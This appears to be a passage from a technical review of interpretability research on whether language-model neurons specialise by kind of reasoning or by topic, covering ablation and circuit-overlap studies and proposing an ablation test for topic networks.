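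The sets of neurons are far from separate. Two random sets of this size would overlap by only about 0.05 per cent, so even tasks of different kinds share roughly 60 times as many neurons as chance would predict. Two tasks of the same kind share less than a quarter of their neurons. The separation between kinds of task is strongest among the few neurons with the most influence. When Han and colleagues selected a larger set, the top 5 per cent of neurons, the overlap was 14.1 per cent for tasks of the same kind and 10.2 per cent for tasks of different kinds.

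Replacement could also make the kinds of task look more separate than they are. The two versions of an addition problem differ by a digit or so, and a grammar neuron probably has almost the same value for both. Swapping one value for the other then does nothing, even if the model needs the neuron to read the problem. Mean and zero ablation don't have this weakness, and Han and colleagues tried both in Qwen2.5-32B. Each cell gives the points lost on tasks of the same kind, then on tasks of other kinds:

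| Ablated neurons | Replacement | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language | 19.6 / 0.4 | 6.2 / 0.6 | 8.5 / 0.7 |
| Formal reasoning | 32.9 / 2.7 | 8.0 / 0.6 | 6.2 / 0.7 |
| Physical reasoning | 14.9 / 3.6 | 1.8 / 0.6 | 3.7 / 0.6 |
| Social reasoning | 5.6 / 1.5 | 1.9 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.6 |

The pattern is the same with all three methods, so replacement is unlikely to have created it. But the losses are much smaller with mean and zero ablation. The model is nearly as good at physical reasoning without its most important physical neurons, although wrong information in those neurons can impair its reasoning.

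Hanna and colleagues had found much less separation in five smaller models, with 2 to 8 billion weights. They compared five language tasks, on grammar and word forms or meanings, with five other tasks, such as naming a country's capital. For each task, they looked for a circuit, a small set of connections that preserves at least 85 per cent of the model's performance when they replace everything else. The median overlap between circuits was 0.15 for two language tasks and 0.11 for a language task and one of the other tasks. However, circuits for language tasks performed other language tasks better than they performed the five other tasks.

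The result may be weaker partly because these circuits treat each layer's feed-forward part as a single component. If two tasks use different neurons in the same layer, their circuits can still share a connection. This would fit Han and colleagues' finding that all four kinds of task rely on neurons in the same middle and late layers.

### Wording again, and GPT-2

Tasks of the same kind also use similar words. Physical tasks mention objects and materials, while social tasks mention people and feelings. Han and colleagues therefore checked whether grouping the tasks by prompt similarity alone would produce the same four groups.

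They grouped the tasks by their shared neurons and compared the result with the four kinds, using the adjusted Rand index. The index is 1 for a perfect match and about 0 for random groups. Then they grouped the tasks by the similarity of their prompts, measured in four ways:

| Tasks grouped by | Agreement with the four kinds |
|---|---|
| Shared neurons | 0.78 |
| Sentence meaning, from a model trained to compare sentences (SBERT) | 0.39 |
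| Average word meaning, from word vectors (GloVe) | 0.36 |
| Words in common (TF-IDF) | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-32B's own token embeddings | 0.04 |

The overlap in neurons between tasks matches the four kinds of task far better than any measure of text similarity does. In a regression that controlled for text similarity, two tasks of the same kind still shared more neurons than two tasks of different kinds. The difference was 0.38 to 0.47 standard deviations when controlling for three of the measures, but only 0.14 when controlling for similarity in sentence meaning. Sentence meaning therefore probably accounts for a good part of the pattern, though not all of it.

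These controls compare the prompts but not the answers. All the arithmetic tasks and several of the programming tasks end in a number, so neurons that help the model produce numbers could be important for all of them. This explanation fits physical reasoning less well, because the answers there are as different as "floats" and "absorbs". Seven of the physical tasks share a prompt format with two worked examples, but so do three of the social tasks.

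As a further check, Han and colleagues ran the analysis on the smallest GPT-2, which has 124 million weights. GPT-2 answered both versions correctly for 77 per cent of the language problems, but for 3 to 9 per cent of the others. Those lower scores fell below the 25 per cent expected from guessing because GPT-2 usually gave the same answer to both versions. Its neurons separated language from the rest, but separated the three kinds of reasoning only weakly, with borderline significance (p = 0.05).

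Han and colleagues conclude that the finer separation depends on being able to do the tasks, since GPT-2 received the same prompts, with the same differences in vocabulary, and didn't show it. This is fairly convincing, but attribution patching would have had trouble finding the separation in GPT-2 even if it existed. A model that gives the same answer to both versions of a prompt makes little use of the difference between them, so the method has little to detect. The result therefore doesn't show that GPT-2's neurons respond in the same way to physical and social prompts.

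This matters for the 2023 study because Galactica-125M is almost exactly the size of that GPT-2. A model this small might have many units that respond to a subject without doing any reasoning specific to it, so the topic networks that Nencka and colleagues found may not reflect computation specific to paleontology or pathology. They still might, because Galactica was trained mostly on scientific papers and may have stored facts about those fields that GPT-2 lacks. Recalling a fact about trilobites is also a different ability from the ones Han and colleagues tested.

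The four kinds of task differ from the subjects in the 2023 study because questions in one subject can require different kinds of reasoning. A paleontology question about which of two rock layers is older may take the same physical reasoning as a question about a stack of books, while one about the age of a fossil may mainly require arithmetic. A model could therefore have separate neurons for physical, formal and social reasoning and still use the same neurons for paleontology and archeology.

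### Medical neurons

*Understanding the Effects of Domain Finetuning on LLMs* (Tanwar, Nathani and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to testing a field of knowledge, in this case medicine. The researchers recorded feed-forward neurons while language models processed 100 million tokens of medical papers. They counted a neuron as active if the value that controls its output was above zero. They then set active neurons to zero in two families of models and tested the models on various medical benchmarks.

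Removing the top 1 per cent of these neurons reduced performance by an average of 20 per cent. Removing 5 per cent reduced it by 62.6 per cent, and removing all of them by 93 per cent. Tanwar and colleagues conclude that the neurons are useful for medical tasks.

That is probably true, but it doesn't show that the neurons are specific to medicine. The researchers selected them using only medical text, without a baseline, so a neuron that is active for any English text would qualify. They also tested the ablation only on medical benchmarks, so the same damage might have appeared on questions about law or football. They report no comparison with ablating random neurons.

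The largest losses suggest general damage. A model that scored 75 per cent and then lost 93 per cent of its performance would score about 5 per cent, while guessing among four options gives 25 per cent. A model that had lost only its medical knowledge but could still process the question and pick an option should score higher than 5 per cent, so the model had probably lost the ability to give a usable answer.

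Tanwar and colleagues also compared general models with versions that had extra medical training. Medical text activated a similar proportion of neurons in both, and largely the same ones, although the researchers had expected it to activate more in the medical versions.

### An ablation test for topic networks

Nencka and colleagues could have tested their networks on the same small server. Their regression already gives a suitable replacement value for every unit, b₀, which is the unit's average over the baseline tokens. Setting a unit to b₀ would remove its average response to the topic without forcing it to an unusual value such as zero.

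The test would have to exclude any units that are next-token scores. Lowering the score for "fossil" makes the model less likely to write "fossil", whatever happens in earlier layers. An ablation that included these scores would seem to confirm that the paleontology network matters for paleontology, but it would only have changed the output directly. Ablating only the feed-forward neurons would avoid this problem.

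Galactica-125M probably can't answer many exam questions, so it would be better to measure how well it predicts the next token in real texts from each of the five fields. Ablating each of the five networks and testing the model on all five fields gives 25 results. If each network contributes especially to its own topic, the five results in which network and field match should show the most damage. Medical imaging and pathology would be the hardest pair to separate. Repeating the ablation with many random sets of neurons, matched for layer and typical size, would show how much damage to expect from losing that many neurons.

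The proposal to remove everything outside a topic's network needs the reverse test, in which the researcher keeps the network and overrides all the other units. Hanna and colleagues measure the result with a ratio called faithfulness:

F = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

m is the performance of the intact model, m_∅ is its performance when the researcher overrides everything, and m_C is its performance when only the network keeps its normal values. An F of 1 means the network alone does as well as the whole model, and an F of 0 means it adds nothing. A paleontology network would probably score low, because the regression excludes units that are equally active for paleontology and the baseline, and those include most of the units the model needs to write a sentence.
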